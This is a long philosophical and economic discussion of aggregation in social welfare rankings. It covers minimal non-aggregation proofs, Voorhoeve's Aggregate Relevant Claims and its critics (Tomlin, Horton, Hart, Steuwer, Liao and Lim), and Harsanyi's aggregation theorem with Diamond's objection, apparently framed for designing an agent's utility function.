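Minimal non-aggregation is weaker than Scanlon's verdict that the broadcast should be interrupted for the injured Jones whether or not he is badly off overall. The condition protects only the worst-off person, and only if that person is below some level of poverty (say 10) and the best-off people are above some level of affluence (say 80). The plain sum and the priority-weighted sums still violate it, because in these sums enough small gains always outweigh a large loss. Leximin satisfies it but violates minimal aggregation.

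### How the conditions conflict

Let A be (3, 100, 100, 100, 100) and B be (2, 200, 200, 200, 200).

1. By minimal aggregation, B is at least as good as A.
2. Copy both outcomes 304 times. B now has 304 poor people at 2 and 1,216 rich people at 200. By replication invariance, it is still at least as good as the copied A.
3. Starting from the copied B, take 1 from every rich person and give 3 to one of the poor. By minimal non-aggregation, this doesn't make things worse.
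4. Share the 3 equally among all the poor, so that each gains about 0.01. By Pigou-Dalton, this doesn't make things worse either.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been 101 rounds. The rich are now at 99 and the poor at about 2.997.
6. Everyone is now worse off than in the copied A, where the levels are 100 and 3. By weak Pareto, the copied A is better than this outcome, which is at least as good as the copied B.
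7. So the copied A is better than the copied B, and by replication invariance A is better than B. This contradicts step 1.

The same contradiction would follow, with more copies and more rounds, if the poor person in B lost only a thousandth or if the others gained a million each. Anyone who keeps the other conditions must therefore accept that no gain to the rich, however large, can justify any loss to the poor person.

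### Which condition to give up

Giving up weak Pareto looks hopeless, since it would mean denying that something better for everyone is better. It also wouldn't be enough if minimal non-aggregation protected gains of every size, as Fleurbaey and colleagues prefer, because with that version they derive a contradiction without using weak Pareto or Pigou-Dalton.

There is some evidence against Pigou-Dalton. According to *Does the Gini index represent* (2024), Amiel and Cowell found in 1992 that students often disapproved of transfers from richer to poorer people, especially transfers that didn't involve anyone at the extremes of the distribution. But the transfers in the proof all go to people among the worst-off, so this finding gives us little reason to reject them.

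Without Pigou-Dalton, we could rank outcomes by thresholds at, say, 3, 6, 9 and so on. The outcome with fewer people below 3 is better. If those numbers are equal, we compare how many are below 6, and continue upwards. If every count is tied, we use a priority-weighted sum. This ranking protects any gain of at least 3 to the worst-off, but it counts some very mild redistribution as making things worse. If someone at 3.5 gives 1 to someone at 0.5, for example, two people are below 3 instead of one.

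Giving up transitivity would have to mean allowing circles, because Fleurbaey and colleagues need only the assumption that "better" never runs in a circle. They examine a model based on proposals by Scanlon and the philosopher Thomas Nagel. In it, a person's complaint about an outcome is how far it leaves them below their level in the alternative, with more weight on losses at low levels. The outcome with the smaller maximum complaint is better. Suppose we measure complaints as differences between square roots, and compare three outcomes:

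- P: (1, 1, 15)
- Q: (1, 0, 17)
- R: (0, 0, 25)

P is better than Q, because the second person's complaint about Q is 1 and the third person's complaint about P is 0.25. Q is better than R, because the largest complaint about Q is 0.88 and the largest about R is 1. But R is better than P, because the largest complaint about R is 1 and the third person's complaint about P is 1.13 when the alternative is R. These rankings form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them.

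The circle disappears if we measure each person's complaint against the best they could get from any available option. With all three outcomes available, this version of the model selects Q, because Q and R tie on the largest complaint and Q's second largest is smaller. But if R becomes unavailable, the model selects P. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne disagree about whether a theory of permissible action may let the choice between P and Q depend on R's availability, with two thinking it may not and one thinking it may. This approach doesn't help someone writing a utility function with fixed scores, since removing R can't change the order of P and Q.

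Fleurbaey and colleagues wanted a priority that is neither absolute nor outweighed by enough trivial gains to others. For rankings of outcomes, they found no promising way to weaken minimal non-aggregation and keep such a priority. But they could weaken minimal aggregation by applying it only to gains below a poverty line. We add up how far everyone falls short of the line, after priority weighting, and prefer the outcome with the smaller total. Only if the totals are equal do we compare the priority-weighted sums of everyone's welfare.

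With the line at 10, this ranking favors raising one person from 9 to 9.01 even if everyone else falls from 100 to 10. Below the line it aggregates fully, so enough small losses to poor people outweigh a large loss to one of them. If the person who might die and the people with headaches are all below the line, enough headaches therefore outweigh the death, which is the conclusion in dispute.

### Should copying the population matter?

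Copying a population changes neither anyone's circumstances nor the proportion of people at each level. If a policy is better for one village, it is hard to see how it could be worse for a hundred identical villages that have no contact with each other. Fleurbaey and colleagues find this compelling, though they mention the possible reply that inequality may be more alarming in a large population because more people are badly off. The geometric Gini fits this reply, since its aversion to inequality increases with the number of people. But copying also multiplies the people who benefit from the inequality, so anyone who makes this reply needs a further reason for giving them less weight.

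Minimal non-aggregation also has troubling effects without any copying. In a population of 1,520 people, steps 3 to 5 take 101 from each of 1,216 rich people so that the other 304 can gain slightly less than 1 each. Each round looks acceptable because no rich person loses more than 1 in it, but every rich person loses in all 101 rounds. Parfit's million choices had the same structure. This makes minimal non-aggregation at least as suspicious as replication invariance.

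### Fixed numbers and fixed shares

Sakamoto distinguishes two stronger forms of aggregation in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2023, last revised January 2025). Under quantitative aggregation, some fixed number of people with large enough gains can outweigh one person's small loss, whatever the size of the population. Under ratio aggregation, the number of people needed is some fixed share of the population.

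Sakamoto proves that quantitative aggregation conflicts with minimal non-aggregation even without replication invariance or Pigou-Dalton. Suppose that ten people who each gain 2 can outweigh one person's loss of 1, and that a gain of 3 to the worst-off person can outweigh a loss of 1 to each of the best-off. Three people start at 5 and 120 people start at 100. Each of the three gains 3 in turn, and each time all 120 lose 1. This leaves the three at 8 and the 120 at 97. Each of the three then loses 1 four times, and each time a different ten of the 120 gain 2 each. This leaves the three at 4 and the 120 at 99. No step made things worse, but everyone is worse off than at the start.

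So abandoning replication invariance allows only some kinds of aggregation. Rankings like the geometric Gini, whose weights shrink by a constant factor from each person to the next better-off one, still fail to satisfy even ratio aggregation. Sakamoto considers a mild version in which each weight is about 1% smaller than the last, applied to the square root of welfare. It ranks a million people at 100 above an outcome with one person at 90, 999 people at 100 and 999,000 at 300. The people at 300 are so far up the order that their weights are almost zero.

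Ratio aggregation is consistent with minimal non-aggregation, Pigou-Dalton and weak Pareto if we give up replication invariance. Sakamoto's proposal combines the total shortfall below a poverty line θ with average welfare:

$$V_n = w\sum_{W_i<\theta}(W_i-\theta)+(1-w)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i W_i.$$

The weight $w$ is between 0 and 1 and may depend on the number of people, $n$. Take a town of 100 people with θ = 10 and $w$ = 0.4, where one person is at 4 and the other 99 are at 100.

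| Outcome | Total relative to the line | Average welfare | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | −6 | 99.04 | 57.02 |
| Poor person gains 3, the other 99 lose 1 each | −3 | 98.08 | 57.65 |
| Poor person loses 1, 50 others gain 3 each | −7 | 100.53 | 57.52 |

Both changes are improvements, as minimal non-aggregation and ratio aggregation require. The formula also settles the earlier case where either one person falls from 100 to 10 or N people fall from 100 to 99.99. If θ is 50 and $w$ is 0.4, the one person's fall is worse for every N, because it lowers the score by more than 16, while the small falls lower it by less than 0.006 even if they affect everybody else.

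However, the designer can't choose the amounts and the share freely. In a large population, no value of $w$ satisfies both conditions unless the share is at least the square of the ratio of the small loss to the protected gain. If the small loss is 1 and the protected gain is 3, for example, the share must be at least a ninth. Sakamoto overlooks this limit in the proof, but the orderings exist for large enough shares.

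They have three drawbacks. The change in the last row is an improvement in the town of 100 people, but it makes things worse in three copies of the town taken together. The shortfall is a total, so its effect on the score triples, while the average stays the same. For the same reason, 23 people gaining 3 each are enough to outweigh the poor person's loss of 1 in the town, but in a country of ten million it takes about 2.2 million people.

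The poverty line also matters a great deal. If θ is 50, a person who falls from 190 to 60 gets no special protection, because only the effect on average welfare counts.

The formula limits only what small gains can justify. Sakamoto points out that with $w$ at 0.2 and θ at 0, the formula favours lowering one person from 0 to −100 if everyone else rises from 100 to 200. Sakamoto calls this a "morbid judgment" and suggests capping how much each person's welfare can count. With such a cap, however, large gains to people already well off would count for almost nothing.

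### Whether people accept the conditions

Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden surveyed people in London and Norway about both tyrannies, in a study they first circulated as *The Tyranny Puzzle in Welfare Economics* (2010). In one scenario, people with incomes of £50,000 would each lose £1 so that a person with an income of £10,000 could have more. Respondents who approved then said how large the poorer person's gain would have to be. In the other, the poorer person would lose £1 and better-off people would each gain £100. Respondents who approved then said how many better-off people would have to gain. About half the respondents saw the scenarios in the opposite order.

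A majority rejected both tyrannies, but the amounts they named varied widely. More than half of the answers about the poorer person's gain were less than a tenth of the median or more than ten times it, and the same was true of about 80% of the answers about the number of people. Almost a quarter (22.6%) thought a single better-off person gaining £100 was enough. The survey therefore supports the general pattern of judgments much better than any particular values for a formula.

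The answers are also about money, and some respondents explained that £1 matters less to a rich person. Someone who adds up welfare could give the same reason. Others appealed to what people had earned or deserved, which none of the formulas include.

Rejecting both tyrannies leads to a contradiction only if the population is large enough. Suppose a respondent requires a gain of £100 in the first scenario and ten better-off people in the second, and would give the same answers at slightly different incomes. If they also accept Pigou-Dalton, weak Pareto and replication invariance, the steps of the proof produce a contradiction in a population of 111,111. If they require £10,000 and a thousand people instead, the same steps produce one in a population of about a billion. Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden conclude that the conflict is a practical problem for many respondents. They note that if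 we count everyone who may live in the future, the population would be large enough to make it a problem for everyone who rejected both tyrannies.

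## Limiting which claims may be added together

Instead of looking for a better way to add up everyone's welfare, an agent could first decide whose claims may be added at all. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, proposes a rule of this kind, which he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. It concerns whom we ought to help, not which outcome is better, and it has five clauses:

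1. Everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim to the agent's help.
2. Claims compete if the agent can't satisfy them together.
3. A claim is stronger the more its holder would gain from help, and the lower the level of welfare from which the holder starts.
4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
5. The agent should satisfy the largest total of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

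The clauses contain no numbers, so suppose that a claim against death has a strength of 100, a claim against paraplegia 40 and a claim against a mild migraine 0.01. Suppose also that a relevant claim must be at least a twentieth as strong as the strongest competing one. If one person is dying and three people face paraplegia, the three claims are relevant and add up to 120, so the agent helps the three. If a billion people have mild migraines instead, their claims add up to ten million, but none is relevant because each would need a strength of at least 5, so the agent saves the life. A sizeable minority of people give both of these answers in surveys.

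### Why weak claims might not count

Voorhoeve decides which claims are relevant using the test behind Kneer and Viehoff's third experiment. A weaker claim is relevant to a stronger one if the person who has the weaker claim may put it first. He thinks you may save yourself from being bedridden for life rather than save a stranger from death, but you may not let the stranger die to spare yourself a single day in bed.

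The philosopher Aart van Gils explains how this test leads to the rule. We imagine ourselves in each person's position, with as much self-concern as morality allows. In the migraine case everyone agrees, because even the people with migraines must accept that the stranger's life comes first. In the paraplegia case, each person may insist on their own claim, so no choice can satisfy everyone. The agent adds claims together only when they conflict in this way. *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2017) expresses the same idea in terms of sympathy. We should count a person's claim if we could sympathize with their wish to put it before the strongest competing claim.

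Van Gils also reports an objection from Julius Schönherr, who thinks this argument begs the question. If I may not put my headache ahead of a stranger's life, it follows only that my claim doesn't outweigh the stranger's by itself. My claim could still have weight in proportion to its strength, and a billion small weights might add up to a great deal.

In *Aggregation and self-sacrifice*, Brown (2022) objects that the test creates a spurious link between aggregation and egoism, because the more selfishness morality permits, the weaker the claims that pass. Someone who thinks we may keep a finger rather than save a stranger's life must say that enough fingers outweigh a life. But if they think we must give up anything short of our own life, they must say that no number of people facing paraplegia could outweigh one death. It is hard to see why these opinions should go together, since utilitarians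 demand more self-sacrifice than almost anyone and also add up all claims.

Another justification appeals to respect. Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, points out that we would trivialize a dying person's situation if we told them we couldn't save them because we were busy preventing headaches, but not if we were preventing many people from becoming paraplegic. This seems right, but we can't use it to work out which harms are comparable, since we need to know that before we can tell which explanations are disrespectful. Steuwer relies on Voorhoeve's test to identify the comparable harms.

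### When people on the same side have different claims

In these examples, everyone on the same side has the same claim. *On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin 2017) shows that the rule goes wrong when claims on the same side differ. Suppose a severe impairment has a strength of 10.1 and a mild one 2, and the cut-off is still a twentieth. A mild impairment is then relevant to a severe one, and a severe one is relevant to death, but a mild one is not relevant to death.

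An agent can save either group A, one dying person, or group B, ten people facing severe impairment. Then one person facing mild impairment joins group A, and a billion such people join group B.

| | Total for group A | Total for group B | Whom the agent saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone joins | 100 | 101 | B |
| After they join | 100 + 2 = 102 | 101 | A |

The newcomer in group A has a relevant claim because the strongest competing claim is to avoid a severe impairment. The billion newcomers in group B don't, because the strongest claim competing with theirs is to avoid death. The agent therefore abandons group B after a billion more people have joined it.

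Tomlin says this violates a principle he calls Equal Consideration for Equal Claims, which requires us to give equally strong claims equal weight when deciding which group to save. Respect for the dying person can't explain the change either. The agent was already prepared to let that person die for the sake of the ten, so it is hard to see how saving the same ten along with a billion others would be disrespectful.

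We could avoid this result by comparing every claim with the strongest one on either side. No mild claim would then count, so Group B would win both before and after the change. But suppose a lifeboat crew can reach either a hundred people facing mild impairment or ten facing severe impairment. The mild claims are relevant and total 200, against 101 for the severe claims, so the crew sets off towards the hundred. Then they learn that a dying person is with the hundred. The mild claims are no longer relevant, and the dying person's claim of 100 is less than the 101 on the other side, so the rule implies that the crew should turn around and go to the ten.

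This violates what Tomlin calls the Principle of Addition, that adding a claim to a group can't make the group less worth choosing over a fixed alternative.

He also considers letting a claim count if it is at least as strong as some other relevant claim. Suppose one dying person is on one side and a huge number of people facing mild impairment are on the other. The agent saves the dying person. But if someone facing mild impairment joins the dying person's side, the new claim is relevant to the equal claims opposing it. All the mild claims then become relevant, and the dying person loses to the larger group because of who else is on their side.

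Tomlin suspects that no version of clause 4 can satisfy both principles. If different groups face different standards, equal claims can get unequal treatment. If everyone faces a single standard, adding a new claim can raise it and disqualify other claims on the same side. He had been prepared to accept the view until he worked out these cases.

### Comparing claims step by step

Several philosophers have replied that a claim can be relevant to one part of a decision and irrelevant to another. In Victor Tadros's *Localized Restricted Aggregation* (2019), small harms can't count directly against saving someone from a much larger one, but they can counterbalance other reasons for saving that person. In Tomlin's case, the billion mild claims can cancel the one mild claim beside the death, but they can't count against the death itself. That leaves the ten severe claims against the death, and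 group B wins by 101 to 100.

Van Gils and Tomlin later turned this idea into a procedure, which van Gils calls sequential claims-matching. The agent starts with the strongest claim and checks whether the other side has enough relevant claims to match it. If it doesn't, the agent satisfies the strongest claim. If it does, the agent sets the matched claims aside and repeats the check with the strongest remaining claim. In Tomlin's case, the ten severe claims match the death. That leaves one mild claim against a billion, so the agent helps group B. In the lifeboat case, the ten severe claims match the death and the hundred mild claims are left unopposed, so the crew keeps going.

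But Kamm's sore throat now determines who lives, because the two deaths match and the sore throat is the only claim left. Tomlin himself worries that one mild headache could determine whether we save hundreds of thousands of lives, if everything else matched. In Kneer and Viehoff's snake story, more than half of the respondents chose a coin flip over letting one mild headache determine the choice.

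Steuwer keeps the matching but adds a veto. Anyone with a strong claim can exclude all claims that are irrelevant to theirs, on both sides, if counting those claims would leave their own unsatisfied. The patient on the side without the sore throat can therefore exclude it, and the agent may flip a coin. In Tomlin's case the veto changes nothing, since the ten severe claims outweigh the death anyway. In Steuwer's own version, the ten severe claims exactly equal the death, so the dying person would veto the mild claims and the result would be a tie despite the billion extra people.

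The veto also means that equal claims added to opposite sides don't always cancel out. Suppose the first side has a dying person and six people facing mild impairment, and the second has eleven people facing severe impairment. Ten of the severe claims match the death, and the six mild claims (12) outweigh the remaining severe one (10.1), so the agent saves the first side. If we add one more dying person to each side, the one on the second side can veto the mild claims, and the second side wins. Steuwer accepts this result because someone now has a complaint that nobody had before.

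Hart changes the order of matching with a rule called Match by Closeness, which pairs claims with the relevant claims nearest to them in strength, wherever possible. He argues that someone who loses out deserves the best available explanation. If we can't prevent a person's paraplegia, it is better to tell them that we are preventing other people's paraplegia than that we are saving fingers. In Tomlin's case, his rule pairs the lone mild claim with one of the billion, and the ten severe claims then outweigh the death.

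In *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, Liao and Lim (2024) instead draw a fixed line. The agent can add up claims above the line and weigh them against one another, but claims below it never count against claims above it. They suggest drawing the line at harms to the basic capacities people need for a good life, such as thinking and moving about. Death, paralysis and the loss of a finger are above it, while liver spots, grazes and hangovers are below.

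If the line falls between severe and mild impairment, no mild claim counts in Tomlin's case, and the rule favors group B both before and after the change. If mild impairment is also above the line, the billion claims count in full. Under this rule, if mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment and severe impairment is relevant to death, then mild impairment is relevant to death. Anyone who accepts the rule must therefore give up one of the judgments that produced Tomlin's problem.

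The table shows each rule's result, with group A first in each pair. It sets the threshold rule's cutoff between severe and mild impairment.

| Rule | 1 dying and 1 mild, or 10 severe and a billion mild | 1 dying and 100 mild, or 10 severe | Kamm's sore throat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the strongest opposing claim | A | A | Coin flip allowed |
| Compare with the strongest claim on either side | B | B | Coin flip allowed |
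| Sequential claims-matching | B | A | Sore throat decides |
| Steuwer's matching with a veto | B | A | Coin flip allowed |
| Hart's matching by closeness | B | A | Sore throat is left unmatched |
| Liao and Lim's threshold | B | B | Coin flip allowed |

Of these rules, only Steuwer's avoids Tomlin's bad results, keeps the lifeboat on course and lets the agent flip a coin in Kamm's case. Hart's matching would need a further rule to allow the coin flip. The lifeboat also stays on course under the threshold rule, but only because the crew would have headed for the ten from the start.

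Liao and Lim's preferred version makes it optional to satisfy claims below the line. An agent that can prevent either five or ten people's liver spots may choose the five. They accept this because requiring the agent to choose the ten seems worse to them. If we then added one dying person to each side, either the agent would have to choose who lives based on liver spots, or adding an equal claim to each side would change what the agent must do.

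### Horton's dilemma

In *Always Aggregate* (2018), Joe Horton argues that every form of limited aggregation has one of two unacceptable consequences. Hart restates the argument with death, paraplegia, the loss of a limb and the loss of a finger. Each harm counts as much as two of the next, so we can give them strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1. A claim is relevant if it is at least a quarter as strong as the one it opposes.

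Suppose an agent can save either one person's life or a thousand people's fingers, and it saves the life. Then a hundred people who will each lose a limb join the dying person's side, and five people who will each lose a limb join the other side. Under sequential matching, four of the five limbs match the death, and the fifth cancels one of the hundred. The remaining 99 limbs, with a weight of 2 each, total only 198, so the thousand fingers outweigh them. The agent therefore switches sides, even though the side it leaves gained twenty times as many limbs as the other. It would still switch if the hundred people faced paraplegia instead.

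Hart thinks this is devastating for any view that implies it. His own rule avoids it by matching the five limbs with five of the hundred, which leaves nothing relevant to outweigh the death. Steuwer's veto also prevents the switch here, though Hart thinks Steuwer's view fails in a related example.

The other consequence arises when we combine two choices:

- In one choice, five limbs outweigh one life, by 10 to 8.
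- In the other, a thousand fingers outweigh a hundred people's paraplegia, by 1,000 to 400.

Now suppose the agent must save either the dying person and the hundred facing paraplegia, or the people who would lose limbs and fingers. Hart's rule matches the limbs with some of the paraplegia claims, which leaves the dying person's claim unopposed. The dying person and the hundred therefore win, although each group lost when considered separately.

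Hart replies that no limited view can avoid this kind of result, because we can divide the same people differently. One life outweighs any number of fingers, and a hundred people's paraplegia outweighs five limbs. So under this division, the agent should help the dying person in one choice and the hundred in the other. Whatever the agent does in the combined case will conflict with what the view recommends under one of the two divisions. Steuwer makes the same argument with different numbers.

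Hart doesn't find this alarming, since wholes often differ from the sum of their parts. A football team can be weaker in every position and still win because its players work well together. But teamwork changes how the players perform. Combining the groups changes only the explanation we can give to the people we don't save, and leaves everyone's injuries the same. That may be enough for a view about duties, but it is a weak reason to think that one outcome has become better than another.

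Hart also explains why he accepts this result but not the earlier one. When a hundred lost limbs are added to one side and five to the other, one addition is larger and its claims are no weaker. When a hundred cases of paraplegia are added to one side and a thousand lost fingers to the other, the first addition has stronger claims but the second has more of them, so it is less clear which should help its side more.

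Horton imagines that each choice has its own pair of buttons. If your arms are too short to reach both pairs at once, you make two separate choices and save the limbs and the fingers. If your arms are slightly longer, you can press two buttons together and save the dying person and the hundred. Hart answers that what matters is whether one choice restricts the other, not how long your arms are. On his view, the agent should treat the choices separately if the buttons are independent, but as one if saving the limbs makes it impossible to prevent the paraplegia.

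### Hospitals with a budget

Aggregate Relevant Claims applies only when claims compete, and Tomlin points out that most decisions about health budgets don't meet that condition. Suppose a hospital has $1 million. Two patients need life-saving operations that cost $500,000 each, and a billion people need headache pills that cost a tenth of a cent each. The hospital can afford to treat any two of these people, so no two claims compete in the sense of clause 2, and the rule doesn't apply.

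We could extend it by comparing every claim on the budget with the strongest one. But suppose the hospital can save a dying patient cheaply and must then choose between a few very expensive treatments for severe impairment and many cheap ones for mild impairment. The dying patient's claim would exclude the claims of people with mild impairment, even though the hospital will save that patient either way.

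Another possibility is to decide who gets the money one part at a time. In Tomlin's example, a budget of $1 million could pay for one life-saving treatment at $500,000, forty treatments for severe impairment at $25,000 each or 10,000 treatments for mild impairment at $100 each. The $500,000 that would save the life could instead treat twenty severely impaired patients, so they get it. Each $25,000 of the rest could treat either one severely impaired patient or 250 mildly impaired ones, so the remaining $500,000 goes to 5,000 mildly impaired patients.

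Yet ten severe claims would have been enough to outweigh the life. The hospital could treat ten of those patients instead of twenty and use the other $250,000 to treat 2,500 more people with mild impairments. But it would then spend money that could have helped save a life on claims that are irrelevant to that life. Tomlin finds it unclear whether this disrespects the dying patient, and says people he has asked disagree. A health service can't apply the rule to its whole budget until it settles this question.

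### Whether these rules can be utility functions

Suppose an agent can save one dying person, ten people facing severe impairment, or a hundred facing mild impairment. Under Aggregate Relevant Claims, the mild claims don't count because they compete with a death. The agent saves the ten, whose claims have a total strength of 101, against 100 for the dying person. If a boulder blocks the way to the dying person, only the severe and mild claims remain. The mild claims are then relevant, and the agent saves the hundred, whose claims total 200, against 101 for the ten.

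Let $U(S)$ be the score for saving the ten and $U(M)$ the score for saving the hundred. The choice among three options requires $U(S) > U(M)$, and the choice between two requires $U(M) > U(S)$. No fixed numbers can satisfy both, so no utility function that scores outcomes can reproduce the rule. The rule violates contraction consistency, the principle that the best option in a set is still the best after some of the others are removed. Liao and Lim attribute the original example to Norcross.

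The rule also ranks these options in a circle when applied to them two at a time. The ten outweigh the life, the hundred outweigh the ten, and the life outweighs the hundred. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve's attempt to solve the resulting problems fails.

Voorhoeve answers by describing the options more fully. On this view, saving the hundred while letting someone die whom we could have saved is a different option from saving them when nobody could reach that person. Tomlin defends the move by pointing out that utilitarians face circles too. Suppose we must give a good to one of three candidates, and one of them would be miserable about losing to a particular rival. The best choices in each pair can then form a circle, unless we include who lost to whom when we describe the options.

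The candidate's misery, though, is a loss of welfare, so a social welfare function takes it into account. In the boulder case, the dying person dies whether the agent saves the ten or the hundred, and everyone's welfare in each of those outcomes is the same with or without the boulder. A function of the form $f(W_1, \ldots, W_n)$ must therefore give each outcome the same score in both situations. The designer could add the list of available options as an input, but the function would then no longer assign one number to each outcome.

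Hart's answer to Horton has the same implication. If the two pairs of buttons are independent, the agent has four possible combinations and ends up saving the limbs and the fingers. If the buttons are linked, only two combinations remain, and the agent saves the dying person and the hundred facing paraplegia, even though the combination it chose from the four is still available. A fixed score for each outcome can't reproduce this change.

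A utility function can represent partial aggregation if the designer gives up one of the judgments in the circle. Suppose ten severe impairments outweigh a death, but no number of mild ones does. By transitivity, no number of mild impairments can outweigh ten severe ones. A sum with a separate cap on each kind of harm can give this result. Steuwer objects that, with enough victims, such a sum would give more weight to preventing one headache than to preventing one additional severe disability.

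Liao and Lim's threshold is easier to write as a function. The agent adds up the harms above the line and gives every harm below it a weight of zero. It would never let someone die to prevent liver spots, and its ranking would contain no cycles. But it would count curing everyone's liver spots as no improvement. The designer could let smaller harms break ties, but then liver spots could decide which of two people lives, and Kamm thinks they shouldn't.

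People who accept partial aggregation disagree about what is above the line. Liao and Lim put lost fingers above it, so on their view enough lost fingers would outweigh a life, which Hart denies. Their view also implies that saving one person's limb would take priority over giving a million people a million dollars each to spend on luxuries. They accept this because they think nobody has a duty to pay for luxuries, but they take no position on which outcome is better.

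### Where relevance ends

None of these rules can be applied until somebody decides which harms are relevant to which. Scanlon suggested that blindness and paralysis are relevant to death, and that missing half an hour of television isn't relevant to extreme pain. Van Gils objects that Scanlon assumes these categories when he should explain them. David Lefkowitz, whom Liao and Lim quote, argues that any boundary along a continuous scale of harms will be arbitrary.

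Liao and Lim reply that their boundary marks a real difference and that vagueness affects every limited view. If a ten-second headache isn't relevant to a lifelong one but a much longer headache is, relevance must begin somewhere in between.

However, on their view, if a 1-inch cut is just above the line and a 0.9-inch cut is just below it, preventing one 1-inch cut takes priority over preventing any number of 0.9-inch cuts. They answer that a 1-inch cut would be above the line only if it did something more serious, such as damaging an important muscle or creating a high enough risk of a dangerous infection. This helps if such effects begin suddenly. But if each extra hundredth of an inch makes movement slightly harder, the line still separates two almost equal harms, as in the spectrum argument. Comparative views can avoid this problem by letting enough 0.9-inch cuts outweigh a 1-inch cut,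 but they then produce circular rankings of some harms.

Voorhoeve's test is meant to set a non-arbitrary cut-off for which claims are relevant, but Kneer and Viehoff found that people answer it differently. Van Gils thinks such disagreement is acceptable when a private person decides whom to rescue, because morality leaves some room for individual judgment. An institution has to settle the question, since people need to know how it will treat them. The same seems true of any agent whose choices affect many people, so its designer would have to choose a cut-off and defend it to those whose claims it excludes.

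## Applying the choice under risk

Rules about relevant claims assume that the agent knows what will happen to each person, but usually it knows only the probabilities. Suppose ten billion people each have a headache. A pill would cure it, with a one-in-a-billion risk of killing the person who takes it. Most people would probably accept that risk. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) puts the chance of a fatal injury on a car trip in the United States at about one in ten million, a hundred times higher. But if everyone takes the pill, about ten people will die, and the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 22,000.

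Someone who thinks no number of headaches can outweigh a death has to explain either why the agent may hand out the pills or why it must withhold them from ten billion people who want them.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 John Harsanyi proved that an agent in this position has very little freedom if it accepts three premises. Each person's preferences over gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The agent's own preferences satisfy them too. And the agent follows unanimous preferences: it is indifferent between two gambles if everyone is, and it prefers one of them if somebody does and nobody prefers the other. The agent's utility must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities, with a positive weight for each person:

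$$U(x) = \sum_i w_i u_i(x).$$

Here $u_i$ is the number that von Neumann and Morgenstern derive from person $i$'s choices between gambles.

The proof is short for two people, Ana and Ben, if we assume that some outcomes affect only one of them. Let $F(a, b)$ be the agent's utility when Ana's utility is $a$ and Ben's is $b$. Unanimity ensures that nothing else matters. Set $F(0, 0) = 0$ and compare two bets on a fair coin:

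- heads gives $(a, b)$ and tails gives $(0, 0)$;
- heads gives $(a, 0)$ and tails gives $(0, b)$.

Ana's expected utility is $a/2$ in both bets, and Ben's is $b/2$. They are both indifferent, so the agent must be too:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}F(a, b) + \tfrac{1}{2}F(0, 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}F(a, 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}F(0, b).$$

Since $F(0, 0)$ is zero, $F(a, b) = F(a, 0) + F(0, b)$. Ana is indifferent between a guaranteed utility of $pa$ and a gamble that gives her $a$ with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. Ben is unaffected either way, so $F(pa, 0) = pF(a, 0)$. The agent's utility is therefore proportional to Ana's when only she is affected, and to Ben's when only he is. Adding the two parts gives $F(a, b) = w_A a + w_B b$.

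Suppose everyone would accept a risk of death of up to one in a billion, but no higher, to cure a headache. Death then lowers a person's utility a billion times as much as a headache does. If the agent measures everyone's utility on a common scale and gives everyone equal weight, more than a billion headaches outweigh a death. Anyone who thinks that no number of headaches can outweigh a death has to reject one of these premises.

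Under the theorem, the agent also cannot apply priority weights to these utilities. Suppose Ana can either have a utility of 49 for certain or toss a fair coin for 100 or 0, and her choice affects nobody else. She prefers the coin because its expected utility is 50. But an agent that maximises the expected sum of the square roots of utilities values the certain option at 7 and the coin at 5, so it refuses to let her toss it.

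### Whether these utilities measure welfare

Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that Harsanyi had not shown that we should add up welfare, and John Weymark developed the objection in 1991. The utilities in Harsanyi's theorem represent people's preferences between gambles, and those preferences also depend on how much people dislike risk. If everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare, the theorem implies that the agent should add up the square roots of welfare, which gives a priority-weighted sum that utilitarians reject.

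Harsanyi thought that the risks people are willing to run reveal how much they care about what they stand to gain or lose. In a subtler reply, John Broome argues that we have no precise idea of how much better one life is than another until we have to weigh them against each other. Choices under risk are one of the main places where we do this, so it is reasonable to let those choices settle what the quantities mean. This reply is attractive, but accepting it means adopting a particular way of measuring welfare, and someone who already has another way can decline.

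The Sen–Weymark objection matters less for headaches than for the distribution of welfare. Adding up square roots changes how many small losses it takes to outweigh a large one, but enough of them still do. Someone who believes that no number of small losses can outweigh a large one needs a different objection.

### Diamond's two lotteries

The economist Peter Diamond described a case like this in 1967. Suppose Ana and Ben have equal claims to a single dose of medicine. The agent can give it to Ana or toss a coin to decide who gets it. Having the medicine is worth 1 to either of them, and going without is worth 0.

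| | If heads | If tails | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ana | Ana 1, Ben 0 | Ana 1, Ben 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | Ana 1, Ben 0 | Ana 0, Ben 1 | 1 |

The theorem makes the agent indifferent, but tossing the coin seems fairer because it gives Ben a chance. Diamond blamed the independence axiom for this indifference. Under this axiom, if the agent doesn't mind which of them gets the medicine, we can replace "Ben gets it" with "Ana gets it" in a gamble without changing its value. Making this replacement in the second row turns that row into the first. Diamond accepted the axiom for a person choosing for themselves but not for a society choosing between people.

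Harsanyi replied that the rules of rational choice apply to societies too. An agent that drops the axiom can fail to carry out its own plan. Suppose it adds up the square roots of people's expected utilities. Giving the medicine to Ana scores 1 and tossing the coin scores about 1.41, so the agent tosses the coin. If it lands tails, giving the medicine to Ben scores 1 but another toss scores 1.41, so the agent tosses again. If it keeps reasoning this way, nobody ever gets the medicine. To stop, it has to remember that Ana has already had her chance.

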